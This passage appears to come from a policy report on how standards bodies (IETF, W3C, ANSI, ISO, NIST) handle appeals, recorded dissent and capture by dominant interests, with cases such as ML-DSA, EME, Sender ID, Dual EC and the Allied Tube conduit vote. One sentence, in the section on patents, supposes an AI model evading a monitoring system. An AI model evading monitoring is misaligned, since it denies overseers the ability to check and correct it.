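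Objectors have two months after a decision becomes public to appeal it. RFC 2026 requires an answer within a "reasonable" period and deliberately sets no fixed deadline, to leave room for agreement. The IAB issued its final denial over adoption of the ML-KEM draft more than 14 months after the chairs announced consensus. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft replacement for RFC 2026, was still in last call in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page.

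The IESG (2025) added detailed filing rules in a statement on appeals. An appellant must identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy they want. They must write in English and send the text by email, and the reader must be able to decide the appeal without opening links to outside sites. The IESG refuses appeals that break the IETF's conduct rules, and it tells appellants not to speculate about other people's intentions. If it refuses to process a filing, it must give a reason, and the appellant has at least 14 days to submit a corrected version. The appellant can also appeal the refusal.

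Most of these requirements are routine, but the rule on legal claims is harsher. If an appeal includes a legal claim, the IESG will not process any of the appeal and refers the appellant to the IETF's legal office. A single paragraph about antitrust law can therefore keep the IESG from considering a sound technical argument. The rule about intentions also makes it awkward to argue that a chair had a conflict of interest, which is one of the better reasons to appeal.

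### What the IAB is willing to reconsider

Under RFC 2026, the IAB makes the final decision on technical merit, but it has sometimes reviewed only procedure. In 2015 JFC Morfin, a frequent appellant, challenged the IETF's contribution to a plan for ending US government oversight of key internet registries. The IAB found that the IESG had followed the rules and said that in procedural appeals it could decide only that question. It told Morfin to use the working group's mailing list for his questions about the document's implications.

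In the ML-KEM case, according to a clarification that Wouters reposted in July 2026, the IAB did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion under the rules. It did observe that the area director's first account of the responses had not accurately described the record. Two careful chairs could reach opposite conclusions from the same seven-to-three split, and both decisions would probably survive an appeal under this test. The chair's first judgement therefore matters far more than one would expect from the number of appeal levels above it.

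### The ML-DSA appeal

In April 2026 the TLS working group held a last call on *Use of ML-DSA in TLS 1.3* (Hollebeek, Schmieg and Westerbaan, 2026), a companion to the ML-KEM draft. It specifies how a server can prove its identity with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme. As with ML-KEM, opponents wanted the new scheme used only in combination with an older one.

The chairs declared consensus on 28 April without giving reasons. After several participants challenged this, including one who supported the draft, the chairs put the ratio of supporters to opponents at almost 4 to 1. Bernstein counted 37 to 14, or about 2.6 to 1. His 14 included three people who had objected to all standalone schemes before the last call opened, and Bernstein himself, whose message the chairs had kept off the list. Without those four the ratio is 37 to 10, close to the chairs' figure, so the two sides seem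 to have disagreed mainly about whom to count.

As in the ML-KEM dispute, Bernstein's appeal carried a notice forbidding anyone to modify it or make derivative works. When the IESG announced on 8 July that it had approved the draft, it said an appeal against publication had failed because of a "derivative work notice".

The dates suggest a messier process than a simple dismissal on form. Bernstein first complained to the chairs, and Wouters was already writing in a thread about that complaint on 5 May. Bernstein appealed to the area directors and the IESG on 19 May. Two days later the IESG accepted that appeal and said it would ignore the notice, "in the interest of the community having an available appeal venue". It posted its response on 30 May.

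Turner, one of the chairs, was responsible for the report that accompanied the draft to the IESG. He last changed it on 6 May, before anyone had appealed to the IESG, so the rejection in the July announcement probably refers to the earlier complaint to the chairs. If so, the announcement was misleading, because a reader would think the IESG had never considered the appeal.

Wouters's refusal of the ML-KEM complaint is a clearer example of dismissing a complaint for its form. The IESG then processed a later appeal in that dispute even though it contained a similarly worded notice. Bernstein could have avoided the problem by deleting the one-paragraph notice, and the IETF has a legitimate interest in reusing what people send it. But the IESG twice answered an appeal and disregarded the notice, so nobody had to refuse to read one on that ground.

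### Formal objections and the W3C's Director

At the W3C, someone who disagrees with a decision can register a formal objection. Until 2023 the W3C's founder and Director, Tim Berners-Lee, had the final say on these objections, though staff often acted for him. He also approved new working groups and the publication of finished standards, so he could end up ruling on objections to work he had allowed to begin.

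Member organisations could also appeal certain decisions. If more than 5% of them supported an appeal, the whole membership voted. They first appealed a decision by the Director in 2017, in a dispute over copy protection for online video.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a programming interface that lets a web page play encrypted video. When a viewer starts a film, the browser signals to the page that the film is encrypted. The page uses software called a content decryption module to prepare a licence request, then sends the request to the video company's server. The server returns a licence containing the key, and the module decrypts the film. EME standardises how the page and the module communicate, but the module is usually proprietary and secret.

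Systems like this are a form of digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts what people can do with a file they have received. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing DRM, often even when the person does not infringe copyright. European countries and Canada have similar laws. The American law has exceptions for some security research, but a researcher who opens up a decryption module to look for flaws may still face a lawsuit.

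The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit and W3C member, formally objected to the project in 2013. After losing, according to its resignation letter, the EFF offered to stop opposing EME if W3C members agreed to a covenant not to use anti-circumvention laws in connection with EME unless they also had another legal claim. A studio could still sue somebody who broke the encryption to sell pirated films, but it could not sue a researcher merely for breaking it to find a security hole.

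The W3C already had a model for this in its patent policy, which requires companies that help write a standard to license their relevant patents without royalties. But the covenant would have limited some members' ability to sue over the bypassing itself, which they can do without proving that anyone copied a film. Studios and their suppliers understandably wanted to keep that option. The EFF complains that the W3C's leaders instead offered a non-binding discussion group, which would not report until long after the W3C had finished EME.

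Berners-Lee explained his support for EME in a blog post in February 2017. He expected film companies to use DRM whatever the W3C did. If browsers could not play protected films, the companies would send viewers to their own apps, which could collect more data about them and give them less control. A browser can run the decryption module in a sandbox, which limits what the module can access and do. He also thought EME was better for users than the browser plug-ins it was replacing, which had a poor security record. He agreed that the anti-circumvention laws had serious faults but doubted that the W3C could change them by rejecting EME. The W3C encouraged companies to adopt voluntary guidelines for treating security researchers fairly.

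These arguments were strong, because the major browsers had already built EME and rejecting the standard would not have removed it. The Director overruled the objections on 6 July 2017. Members had discussed a covenant but had not agreed on one, and he did not consider that a reason to withhold the standard. The W3C argued that EME was better than private industry arrangements on accessibility, privacy and openness to new competitors.

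The EFF appealed six days later, arguing that each of these benefits depended on people being free to bypass the DRM for legitimate reasons. A sandbox protects privacy only if it has no security flaws, so outsiders must be able to attack it and publish what they find. EME leaves room for accessibility data, but somebody has to produce it. Software could scan Netflix's whole catalogue and warn viewers with epilepsy about flashing scenes, which people could never do by hand, but it would have to bypass the encryption first. To compete, a new video player needs a licence for a decryption module, and the EFF contended that licensors grant one only to companies that promise not to do lawful things the incumbents dislike.

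The EFF wanted the W3C to ask its members whether they should negotiate a covenant before EME became a standard. Enough members supported the appeal to force a vote, but Mercier (2017), the W3C's head of communications, announced that members would instead approve or reject the decision to publish EME, or abstain. A company that wanted both EME and the covenant could not vote for both. Even a win for the EFF would only have led to further talks with the members and the working group.

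The W3C held back publication until the vote was over. The members approved the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. A simple majority was enough, but the approval rate of about 65% among those voting for or against would have failed under the IEEE's 75% rule. The W3C published EME on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

The EFF's objection was heard through years of argument, a ruling and a vote of the whole membership. But many of the voters stood to gain from EME, and some would have had to give up legal rights under the covenant. The researchers and disabled viewers the covenant was meant to protect had no vote unless they worked for a member. A members' vote on an AI safety standard would have the same weakness if most of the members were AI developers and their suppliers.

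### Decentralized Identifiers

Large companies are sometimes overruled too. A decentralized identifier is a kind of web address for a person, organisation or object, which its owner can control without depending on a central registry. The W3C's specification defines the format of these identifiers, while separate "methods" define how a computer creates them and looks them up. By 2021 developers had registered dozens of methods, some based on blockchains.

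Google, Apple and Mozilla formally objected to making the specification a standard. They argued that no one had demonstrated practical interoperability, because two products that followed the specification could still be unable to read each other's identifiers if they used different methods. Google thought it impossible to judge the core specification properly without also reviewing the methods. Mozilla also objected to the energy used by methods that relied on proof-of-work blockchains, in which computers compete to solve puzzles.

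In June 2022 the W3C overruled all three. It thought a stable core would encourage developers to agree on common methods, and it asked the working group to propose standard methods next and show that the methods worked together. It left the questions of energy use and how decentralised the methods really were for that later work.

The three companies behind the main browser engines could not stop a standard they disliked, but this is weaker evidence of independence from industry than it first seems. Web standards are voluntary, so the companies could leave decentralized identifiers out of their browsers. They would have had much more to lose from a safety rule they had to follow, and would presumably have fought it harder.

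### The W3C Council

In 2023, the W3C replaced its Director with a Council for deciding formal objections. It forms a new Council for each case from its chief executive and the members of the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. Member organisations elect the Advisory Board and most of the Technical Architecture Group. Someone with a serious conflict of interest can give up their seat, and the other potential members can vote to dismiss them, though dismissal is meant to be rare under the rules. According to its guide to formal objections, the W3C seeks fairness by including a wide range of expert views rather than by removing everyone who already has an opinion.

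Before a Council meets, a W3C staff member has 90 days to try to mediate. A compromise counts only if nobody objects to it. For example, if the group revises a technical document, it must seek its participants' consensus on the new text. If mediation fails, the staff member writes a report presenting both positions and may recommend a result. People who think the report is unfair can add their own account.

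The Council can decide on the written material alone or question the people involved. It seeks consensus among its members and votes if it cannot reach it. If it overrules the objection, the original decision stands. If it sustains the objection, it overturns the decision and the working group must reconsider. The Council can advise the group but cannot write the replacement itself.

Objectors carry the burden of persuasion, so they can't just assert that a proposal is bad for privacy and expect the Council to find the evidence. The Council may investigate a claim that seems to have merit, but it doesn't have to investigate every claim that lacks evidence. The W3C argues that placing the burden on objectors keeps cases short and stops every hard decision from reaching the Council. The rule is reasonable for web standards, where anyone can read the specification and test a browser. It would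 be much harder on someone who thought a safety test for AI models was too weak, because the developers would hold most of the relevant data.

The Council also reviews more than procedure. It is meant to reach the right decision for the web, so an objector gets a broader review than the IAB's test of whether a chair stayed within bounds. But the Council can overrule an objection even when the working group broke a rule. Because an overruled objector may have been partly right, the W3C advises the Council to identify concerns that the group should still investigate.

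### Appeals at ANSI and ISO

ANSI requires every organisation it accredits to hear appeals about procedure. Someone who loses there can challenge the approval of an American National Standard before ANSI's Board of Standards Review, usually within 15 working days, and then go to ANSI's Appeals Board. Both boards decide whether the organisation gave the objection a fair hearing, not who was right on a technical question. ANSI can withhold or withdraw its approval if the hearing was unfair.

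At ISO only national bodies can appeal, so an engineer or charity has to persuade their national body to act. A complaint about a subcommittee goes to the parent committee, then to the Technical Management Board, which supervises all the committees, and finally to the ISO Council. A national body has three months to take a complaint to the Council.

ISO allows an appeal on the ground that a decision breaks the rules or harms trade, safety, health or the environment. The second ground could matter a great deal for AI, since a national body could argue that a standard was dangerously weak even if the committee had followed every procedure. But ISO hears appeals about drafts only if they raise a question of principle or the draft might damage ISO's reputation, and an ordinary dispute over a test threshold might meet neither condition.

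### Independence, delay and the record of success

| Body | Last word | Scope of review | Effect on the work | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | IAB; Internet Society trustees if the rules are at issue | Procedure and, on paper, technical merit | Usually continues | Published, though officials may deliberate in private |
| W3C | Council, with a members' vote on some decisions | Procedure and substance | The contested step usually waits | Published, with the names of Council members who took part |
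| ANSI | Appeals Board | Procedure | Varies | Written decision for the parties |
| ISO | ISO Council | Procedure, plus safety and other public interests | Continues up to the final vote | Mainly shared with national bodies |

None of these bodies sends appeals to an outside judge, whereas in some industries a public regulator hears appeals against a private rule-maker. At the IETF, the chairs who made a decision are the first to consider a complaint about it. The IAB is more distant, but the same nominating committee chooses the members of both the IAB and the IESG, and the IAB confirms the committee's choices for the IESG. Internal judges know the technology and the rules, but they also have to keep working with the people whose decisions they review.

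An appeal can come too late to matter if work continues while it is pending. The IAB was still considering an appeal against the adoption of the ML-KEM draft when the last call that led to a declaration of consensus opened. Bernstein asked the IESG to suspend the IETF-wide last call on ML-DSA until it had dealt with his complaint, because objectors would otherwise have to contest the consensus claim and the draft's publication at the same time.

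If every appeal automatically paused work, one determined person could hold up a standard for months. The IETF's public register contains 58 appeals to the IESG between November 2002 and July 2026, and two people, Morfin and Bernstein, filed 24 of them. ISO compromises by letting the committee continue to the final vote but delaying publication until the appeal is over. The delay then comes at the end, when a national body with a good case can still prevent publication.

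It is hard to say how often appeals succeed. The IETF's registers of appeals to the IESG and the IAB don't give outcomes, except for two appeals to the IESG that the appellants withdrew. The IAB register lists 27 appeals between 1995 and October 2025. In July 2003, Harald Alvestrand, then chair of the IETF, reported in *Appeal records* that the IESG's new register held three appeals. The IESG had accepted one and rejected another, and the appellant had withdrawn the third.

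Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the registers probably leave out many disputes that ended well for the objector. Alvestrand noted that the IESG's register did not include appeals to individual area directors. If a chair or area director fixes a mistake after a complaint, the objector doesn't need to appeal to a higher body.

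## How dissent is put on record

An objector who loses an appeal can still put the dissent on record. Recorded dissent is an objection preserved, with its reasons, where people who later use the standard can find it. The table below lists these records from those furthest from the standard to one on its first page.

| Record at the IETF | Who writes it | Who is likely to see it | Whether anyone must answer |
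|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing-list archive | Any participant | People who search the archive | The group must deal with an objection, but nobody has to reply to a given message |
| Working group summary | Usually a chair | The IESG and readers of its announcements | No |
| Ballot position | An IESG member | The authors and anyone who opens the draft's public page | Yes, if it is a blocking "Discuss" |
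| Ruling on an appeal | The IESG or IAB | The objector and people following the dispute | The ruling is the answer |
| Lower status or "N" label | The authors propose it and the IESG approves it | Readers of the first page or the registry | No |
| Note inside the document | The IESG | Everyone who opens the document | No |

### The approval notice for ML-DSA

The mailing-list archive records both sides of an argument in the participants' own words. In April 2026, for example, Stephen Farrell objected to publishing the ML-DSA draft without guidance on when to use it. Dukhovni (2026) replied that he hadn't expected this objection, because a later break in a signature scheme does not carry the same risk as one in a key exchange. Anyone can weigh the two messages, but they are among about 275 on the subject.

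A document shepherd, the person who guides a draft through approval, summarizes all this in a public questionnaire. The questions cover whether the group reached broad agreement or a few people agreed while the rest stayed silent, where consensus was "particularly rough", and whether anyone has threatened to appeal. The shepherd for ML-DSA was Turner, who had made the declaration of consensus that Bernstein was contesting. The IETF's *Shepherd writeup* (2026) does not ask the shepherd to check the summary with the objectors.

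The IESG based its approval notice of 8 July largely on Turner's answers. The notice repeats the chairs' 4-to-1 ratio and lists three opinions from the dispute: that the IETF should not publish a specification for ML-DSA alone, that it should recommend composites (ML-DSA combined with an older scheme), and that it should publish both specifications at the same time. It also lists two requests from the IETF-wide last call. The authors had met one by clarifying the security section. The other was for a separate guidance document, which the IESG dismissed as "obviously out of scope".

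This shows a later reader that people disagreed, and roughly about what. But the notice gives no reasons for the three opinions and no replies to them, so a reader would not learn why opponents wanted a composite or why the majority thought it unnecessary.

Some details also changed between the questionnaire and the notice. Turner had written that some of the 275 messages were about composites and hybrids. In the notice, the IESG wrote that some were off topic and many were repeats. If the off-topic messages were the ones about composites and hybrids, the IESG was calling the objectors' main alternative off topic. Turner had also offered to post Bernstein's complaint to the list if he removed its copyright notice. The IESG left out that offer and reported only that an appeal had been rejected.

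Both texts mention private threats to appeal if the draft did not go forward, without identifying who made them. Supporters could therefore pressure the chairs anonymously, while opponents argued on a public list under their own names.

### Ballots and labels

Members of the IESG can raise objections that must be answered. Under the ballot rules of the IESG (2025), an area director who votes "Discuss" blocks a draft and must post the reasons at the same time. To be approved, an informational document needs one "Yes" and no outstanding Discuss. A standards-track document also needs "Yes" or "No Objection" votes from two-thirds of the directors taking part. A director who opposes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain.

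The IESG's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022) requires authors to address a Discuss but not to act on ordinary comments. A single director cannot hold up a draft forever, because the draft passes if it comes back to a second meeting and no other director has recorded support for the Discuss. If the IESG is deadlocked, its chair can call a final vote, in which approval requires two-thirds in favour and no more than two against.

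Ordinary participants cannot cast these votes, so they need a director to take up their concern. The directors are mostly generalists who review 200 to 400 pages every two weeks, and they may know little about a dispute before its draft reaches them. But a director with no background can spot something that the working group takes for granted and hasn't explained in the document.

The ML-DSA draft marked its entries in the TLS registry "N" for recommended but did not explain why. Jensen (2026), in *Tommy Jensen's Discuss on draft-ietf-tls-mldsa-04*, compared it with the five earlier RFCs that had added such entries. Four came from outside the IETF's consensus process and carried disclaimers of IETF endorsement. The fifth included requirements to keep software from using its entries by default. The ML-DSA draft had neither a disclaimer nor such requirements, so Jensen worried that readers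 would think its "N" meant less than the others. He wanted the document to state any concerns the working group had or, if it had none, to explain why it could not recommend ML-DSA.

Another director, Éric Vyncke, thought the draft should be experimental rather than informational because post-quantum cryptography was still young. He abstained to avoid blocking the community's consensus (Vyncke, 2026, *Éric Vyncke's Abstain on draft-ietf-tls-mldsa-04*). The draft stayed informational.

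Four days after Jensen's vote, Hollebeek and colleagues posted a revision with the full official definition of "N". An "N" means that the IETF has not evaluated the item. It does not necessarily mean that the item is flawed, "only that no consensus exists". The IETF may also use "N" for an item with a narrow purpose. The IESG approved the revision two days later, so Jensen had presumably withdrawn his Discuss.

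The revision answered only part of his request. It still did not mention composites, so an engineer could not tell whether "N" meant that nobody had studied ML-DSA, that it suited only a few uses, or that experts had argued about it for months. The label is just as vague elsewhere. According to the IESG's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3*, the working group initially marked every hybrid "N" because it could not agree on which ones to recommend, then sent the draft through approval again to change one of them to "Y". Standalone ML-KEM is also marked "N", but for different reasons.

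### SPF and Sender ID

The IESG was much more explicit in a note it included in four documents about forged email. Email's basic protocol lets senders put almost any address in the "From" line. In the early 2000s, engineers developed two rival methods that let the owner of a domain, such as example.org, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. A receiving server could look up the list in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and reject mail from other servers.

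The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checked the return address, where mail servers send notices of failed delivery. Sender ID, which Microsoft supported, could also check the "purported responsible address", worked out from the message's headers.

The IETF's MARID working group was supposed to submit a single standard by August 2004. But Microsoft had applied for patents that, according to its updated disclosure to the IETF (Sandbo, 2004), were likely to cover any implementation of Sender ID that checked the purported responsible address. Microsoft offered a free licence, but Tech Monitor reported that every implementer would have to take one out. In the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004), the makers of the widely used SpamAssassin filter refused to deploy the method on those terms. Open-source projects let anyone copy and change their code, which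 is hard to reconcile with requiring each implementer to get permission from Microsoft.

MARID's chairs found no consensus on deploying Sender ID, and Internet News' *MARID Floats Sender ID Compromise* reports that they proposed separating the patented part from the rest. That didn't settle the dispute, and on 22 September the responsible area director announced in *IETF MARID Working Group to Close* (Hardie, 2004) that the group would close. Hardie wrote that participants had disagreed from the start about what domain owners should publish and how receivers should check it. Data from existing deployments did not show that either method was clearly better, and the patents made it harder to compare them on engineering grounds alone. He planned to ask the authors to submit their drafts as experimental documents, so that experience could help settle the matter.

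One technical conflict remained. If a domain had published only an SPF record, Sender ID would use it to check a different address from the one the owner had written it for. Suppose a charity publishes an SPF record that lists its own servers, then hires a contractor to send its newsletter. The message has the contractor's return address but the charity's "From" address. SPF checks the contractor's record and accepts the message. Sender ID may check the charity's record, find that the contractor's server isn't on it, and reject a legitimate newsletter.

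Julian Mehnle appealed against publishing Sender ID with this conflict. The IESG agreed that the conflict "would not be acceptable for a standards track specification", but it allowed the experimental document to be published without technical changes. The IAB (2006) upheld that decision.

RFCs 4405 to 4408 came out together in April 2006, three for Sender ID and one for SPF. *Sender ID* (Lyon and Wong, 2006) has a note from the IESG on its first page, before the abstract. The IESG wrote that there was "no general technical consensus", that the documents had not received full IETF review, and that it took no position on which method was better. It warned that Sender ID users might lose legitimate mail and said this problem had to be solved before the method could join the standards track. It thought documenting both methods would do "less harm" than leaving them undocumented, and invited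 the community to watch them for two years and then seek consensus.

Nobody was responsible for carrying out that review when the two years ended. A message to the IETF's discussion list, *Reclassifying Sender ID and SPF as Historic* (2009), raised the question of retiring both methods, but the IETF did not publish its findings until 2012. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012) reported that the email industry had largely chosen SPF by then. In a survey of a million popular domains, 39.6% had SPF records and fewer than 1% had the newer kind designed for Sender ID.

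The conflict seems to have done less damage than the IESG feared. In one sample of about 150,000 messages, the two methods reached the same result more than 95% of the time. Hotmail found about 80% agreement across billions of messages, and Kucherawy heard of no significant operational problems from the differences. However, these figures do not show how much legitimate mail would have been lost if more servers had rejected messages based on Sender ID.

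The warning about incomplete review proved accurate. SPF allowed domain owners to publish their list in either of two kinds of DNS record. A domain could publish only one kind while a receiver looked only for the other, so both could comply fully and still fail to work together. Kucherawy said this was not caught before publication because SPF had not had proper IETF review.

SPF later became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the standards track. The IESG's *Moving RFC 4405, RFC 4406, RFC 4407 (Sender-ID) to Historic* retired Sender ID in 2020, almost 14 years after publication. The original note had warned readers throughout that time, but it could not compel anyone to revisit the question when the two years ended.

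### Public answers at the W3C and closed papers at ISO and CEN

When a W3C member dissents in the members' review of a proposed standard, the W3C must respond publicly before publishing it. Le Hégaret (2017), who was on the W3C's staff, quoted the rule to explain why Encrypted Media Extensions was not published as soon as the Director approved it. The rule required the Director to publish the substance of any dissent and formally address it at least 14 days before the specification became a Recommendation, the W3C's term for a finished standard.

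The answer does not have to satisfy the objector, but readers see both the objection and the reply before publication. The rule requires the W3C to publish the substance of the dissent and does not mention the member's name, which may help an organisation that fears offending a business partner. It applies only to the members' review, so non-members need another way to get their objections answered.

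The W3C's staff later took over this duty from the Director. In January 2025, wareid pointed out in *Mention of dissent in recommendation resolution is unclear* that the wording seemed to let members dissent without filing a formal objection. The W3C accepted that the text needed attention. The distinction matters because a member may want its doubts on record without starting the lengthy procedure for formal objections. The W3C (2025) has since moved the members' review to an earlier stage, the Candidate Recommendation.

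ISO and CEN also record objections, but the public usually cannot read them. National bodies enter their comments on a draft in a table, often with replacement wording, and the committee writes its response to each one. Delegates can read these tables on restricted websites. The finished standard does not list the countries that opposed it or give their reasons. JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards, also works largely in private.

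Confidentiality can make it easier for delegates to compromise, since their employers and rivals cannot see every concession. But it also makes it hard for an engineer who finds a fault in a published standard to learn whether someone warned the committee about it, or what the committee replied.

Charging for standards also limits outside scrutiny. NIST once approved an encryption method by referring to an IEEE standard instead of printing the specification. The standard was free during NIST's comment period, but researchers later had to pay for it, according to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT). The committee was examining NIST's methods mainly because of a much more serious failure.

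### Dual EC

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys. They usually start with a short, unpredictable seed and use an algorithm to turn it into a long stream of bits. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys.

Dual EC was an algorithm of this kind that the NSA supplied for two overlapping American standards, NIST's SP 800-90 and the financial industry's X9.82. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Starting from a secret number s, it calculated the point sQ and output most of the bits of that point's x-coordinate. It also calculated the point sP, whose x-coordinate became the next secret number.

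The person who chose P and Q could have set P equal to dQ, where d was a number nobody else knew. Then sP would equal d times sQ. The output revealed all but 16 bits of the x-coordinate of sQ, so this person could try the roughly 65,000 possibilities, multiply each resulting point by d, and find the next secret number. From then on, they could predict everything the generator produced.

Cryptographers raised the possibility of a back door while the committees were still drafting the standards. They also found a slight statistical bias in the output. In 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, and separately Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, published analyses of the bias. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the back door at a major cryptography conference in August 2007.

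Discarding enough bits of each output would have fixed both faults. It would have removed the bias, which came from discarding too few, and left an attacker with far too many possibilities to try.

NIST published its standard in 2006 without making that change. It added a way for users to generate their own P and Q, but recommended the original points and required them in products seeking official validation. Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, wrote in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that apparently nobody had ever used the alternative, and concluded that Dual EC should never have been in either standard in that form.

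NIST's staff told the VCAT review that they had kept the original design partly because the Defense Department was already using it. They had also thought a back door unlikely. According to the review's minutes, NIST had asked whether it believed there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Kelsey added that NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, that the drafters had ignored or played down outside criticism, and that someone on the X9.82 editing committee had championed Dual EC.

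ISO included Dual EC in its own standard for random number generators, ISO/IEC 18031, in 2005. ISO's committee papers are not public, so outsiders have much less evidence of how it weighed the same warnings.

In September 2013, news organisations reported on the NSA's programme to weaken commercial encryption, using documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. NIST promptly told people to stop using Dual EC and reopened its standard for comment. It removed the algorithm in a revision published in June 2015. By the time of the review, more than 50 validated cryptographic modules had included Dual EC, and some versions of a well-known library from the company RSA used it by default.

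In 2014, VCAT recommended that NIST document its work more carefully and openly, hire more cryptographers, involve more outside experts, and use open competitions where appropriate. VCAT said NIST could still consult the NSA but had to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. It also wanted NIST's managers to review the requirement to consult the NSA and seek changes if it interfered with producing good standards.

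The review preserved individual opinions unusually well. Federal law on advisory committees prevented its seven experts from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one and VCAT printed them in an appendix. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, thought NIST's staff had probably been too hard on themselves over Dual EC, but still insisted that the NSA must have no veto. A joint summary might easily have lost that difference in emphasis.

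### Later correction and missed warnings

The public warnings about Dual EC made it much easier to correct the standard in 2013, because engineers knew before the leak how the back door could work. The warnings also helped reviewers hold NIST to account, since it could not claim that nobody had noticed the problem. NIST's own files were less helpful. Kelsey found that old drafts, meeting minutes and internal analyses were often hard to locate, and that NIST had credited the NSA's co-authors only in the acknowledgements.

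But NIST did not have to answer a published warning. Six years passed after Shumow and Ferguson's talk before NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm. NIST has since promised to publish the comments it receives on draft standards and address every one in public. Kelsey thought such procedural changes would mostly not be enough without more independent expertise and a different culture at NIST.

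Even a well-reasoned public answer can fail to reach the people who most need it. A company buying a validated security product before 2013 would have seen the official validation and had little reason to look for a conference talk about the product's random number generator. A buyer who sees only the title *Use of ML-DSA in TLS 1.3* in a list of requirements will not learn about the dispute or even the "N" label. That buyer would see a warning only if it appeared in the list itself.

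## How one company or bloc comes to dominate, and the rules against it

A company or bloc dominates a standards body when it can decide the outcome and shut out other views. It can do this by outvoting everyone else, supplying the committee's officers, or paying consultants who don't reveal their client. The NSA got Dual EC into a NIST standard without needing a majority of votes, because NIST's staff relied on the agency for expertise in elliptic curves.

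### Votes, offices, stamina and patents

Where individuals vote, a company can send more employees or pay other people to join. Where countries vote, as at ISO, it has to influence the national committees that decide each country's position. A multinational can join dozens of these committees through its subsidiaries and business partners, which a charity with one office usually can't do.

Chairs and editors have more influence than their single votes suggest. A chair may decide whether the group has answered an objection, as happened in the TLS disputes. An editor writes the first version of a passage, and others have to notice any problem and persuade the group to change it. Both jobs take a lot of time, so the people who volunteer often work for companies with a stake in the result.

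Unpaid participants also drop out. Suppose a committee meets every two months for 30 months and each trip costs $3,000. One person who attends all 15 meetings spends $45,000 and several weeks of work. A large AI developer could easily afford to send ten people, while an academic would probably start missing meetings. In some groups, people earn voting rights by attending, so the academic would lose the vote as well.

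Patents give a company influence that lasts after the committee has finished writing a standard. *IEEE Standards Association Patent Policy* (Mills, 2008), a presentation by a former chair of the IEEE's Standards Board, describes a trend towards getting essential patents into standards, after which the patents' owners can use the standard as leverage. Private data could give AI developers similar influence over safety standards. If only the developer knows how often its model evades a monitoring system, others can't easily check the developer's claim that a proposed limit is impractical.

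### Steel conduit and the National Electrical Code

The best-known case of recruiting voters involved electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt into law almost unchanged. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit but not plastic, and a manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the NFPA to approve its product.

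An expert panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the NFPA's annual meeting. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court described how Allied, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied alone brought 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel group paid more than $100,000 for memberships, registration and attendance.

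At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote. Few recruits had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Assuming all 230 recruits voted as instructed, it would have passed if five of them had stayed home.

The plastic manufacturer appealed to the NFPA's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them. The manufacturer then sued. A jury agreed that Allied had broken no NFPA rule but found that it had unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

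Allied argued that it was trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and that antitrust law protects lobbying. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, holding that a company with an economic interest has no such protection when it takes part in making a private association's decision, even if it follows all the association's rules. Allied could still present accurate scientific evidence to the NFPA or lobby legislatures directly. The dissenters thought the distinction unworkable because nearly everyone expected governments to adopt the code.

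Allied also argued that plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. That fear had some scientific basis, and the jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. But Allied's recruits didn't speak, so they couldn't help the NFPA judge the risk. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The lawsuit compensated the manufacturer, but it came too late to change the 1981 code.

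### An inquiry about boilers

Committee officers can do similar damage without a vote, as the U.S. Supreme Court found in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). Forty-six states had adopted a boiler code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The code required heating boilers to have a device that shuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode.

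McDonnell & Miller, whose version used a float, had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, sold a fixed probe with a short time delay that kept the boiler running when bubbling water briefly dropped below the probe. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. Hardin's employer belonged to a group that bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin helped draft a letter to ASME, which another McDonnell & Miller executive sent. It asked whether a device with a time delay met the code, and was worded to get the answer no.

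ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as they did with any such inquiry. He could answer without consulting the subcommittee if he called the reply unofficial. He wrote that a time delay would give "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level, and an ASME employee signed and sent the reply on 29 April 1971 without checking it. The answer was wrong in general, because a device mounted high enough can delay briefly and still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

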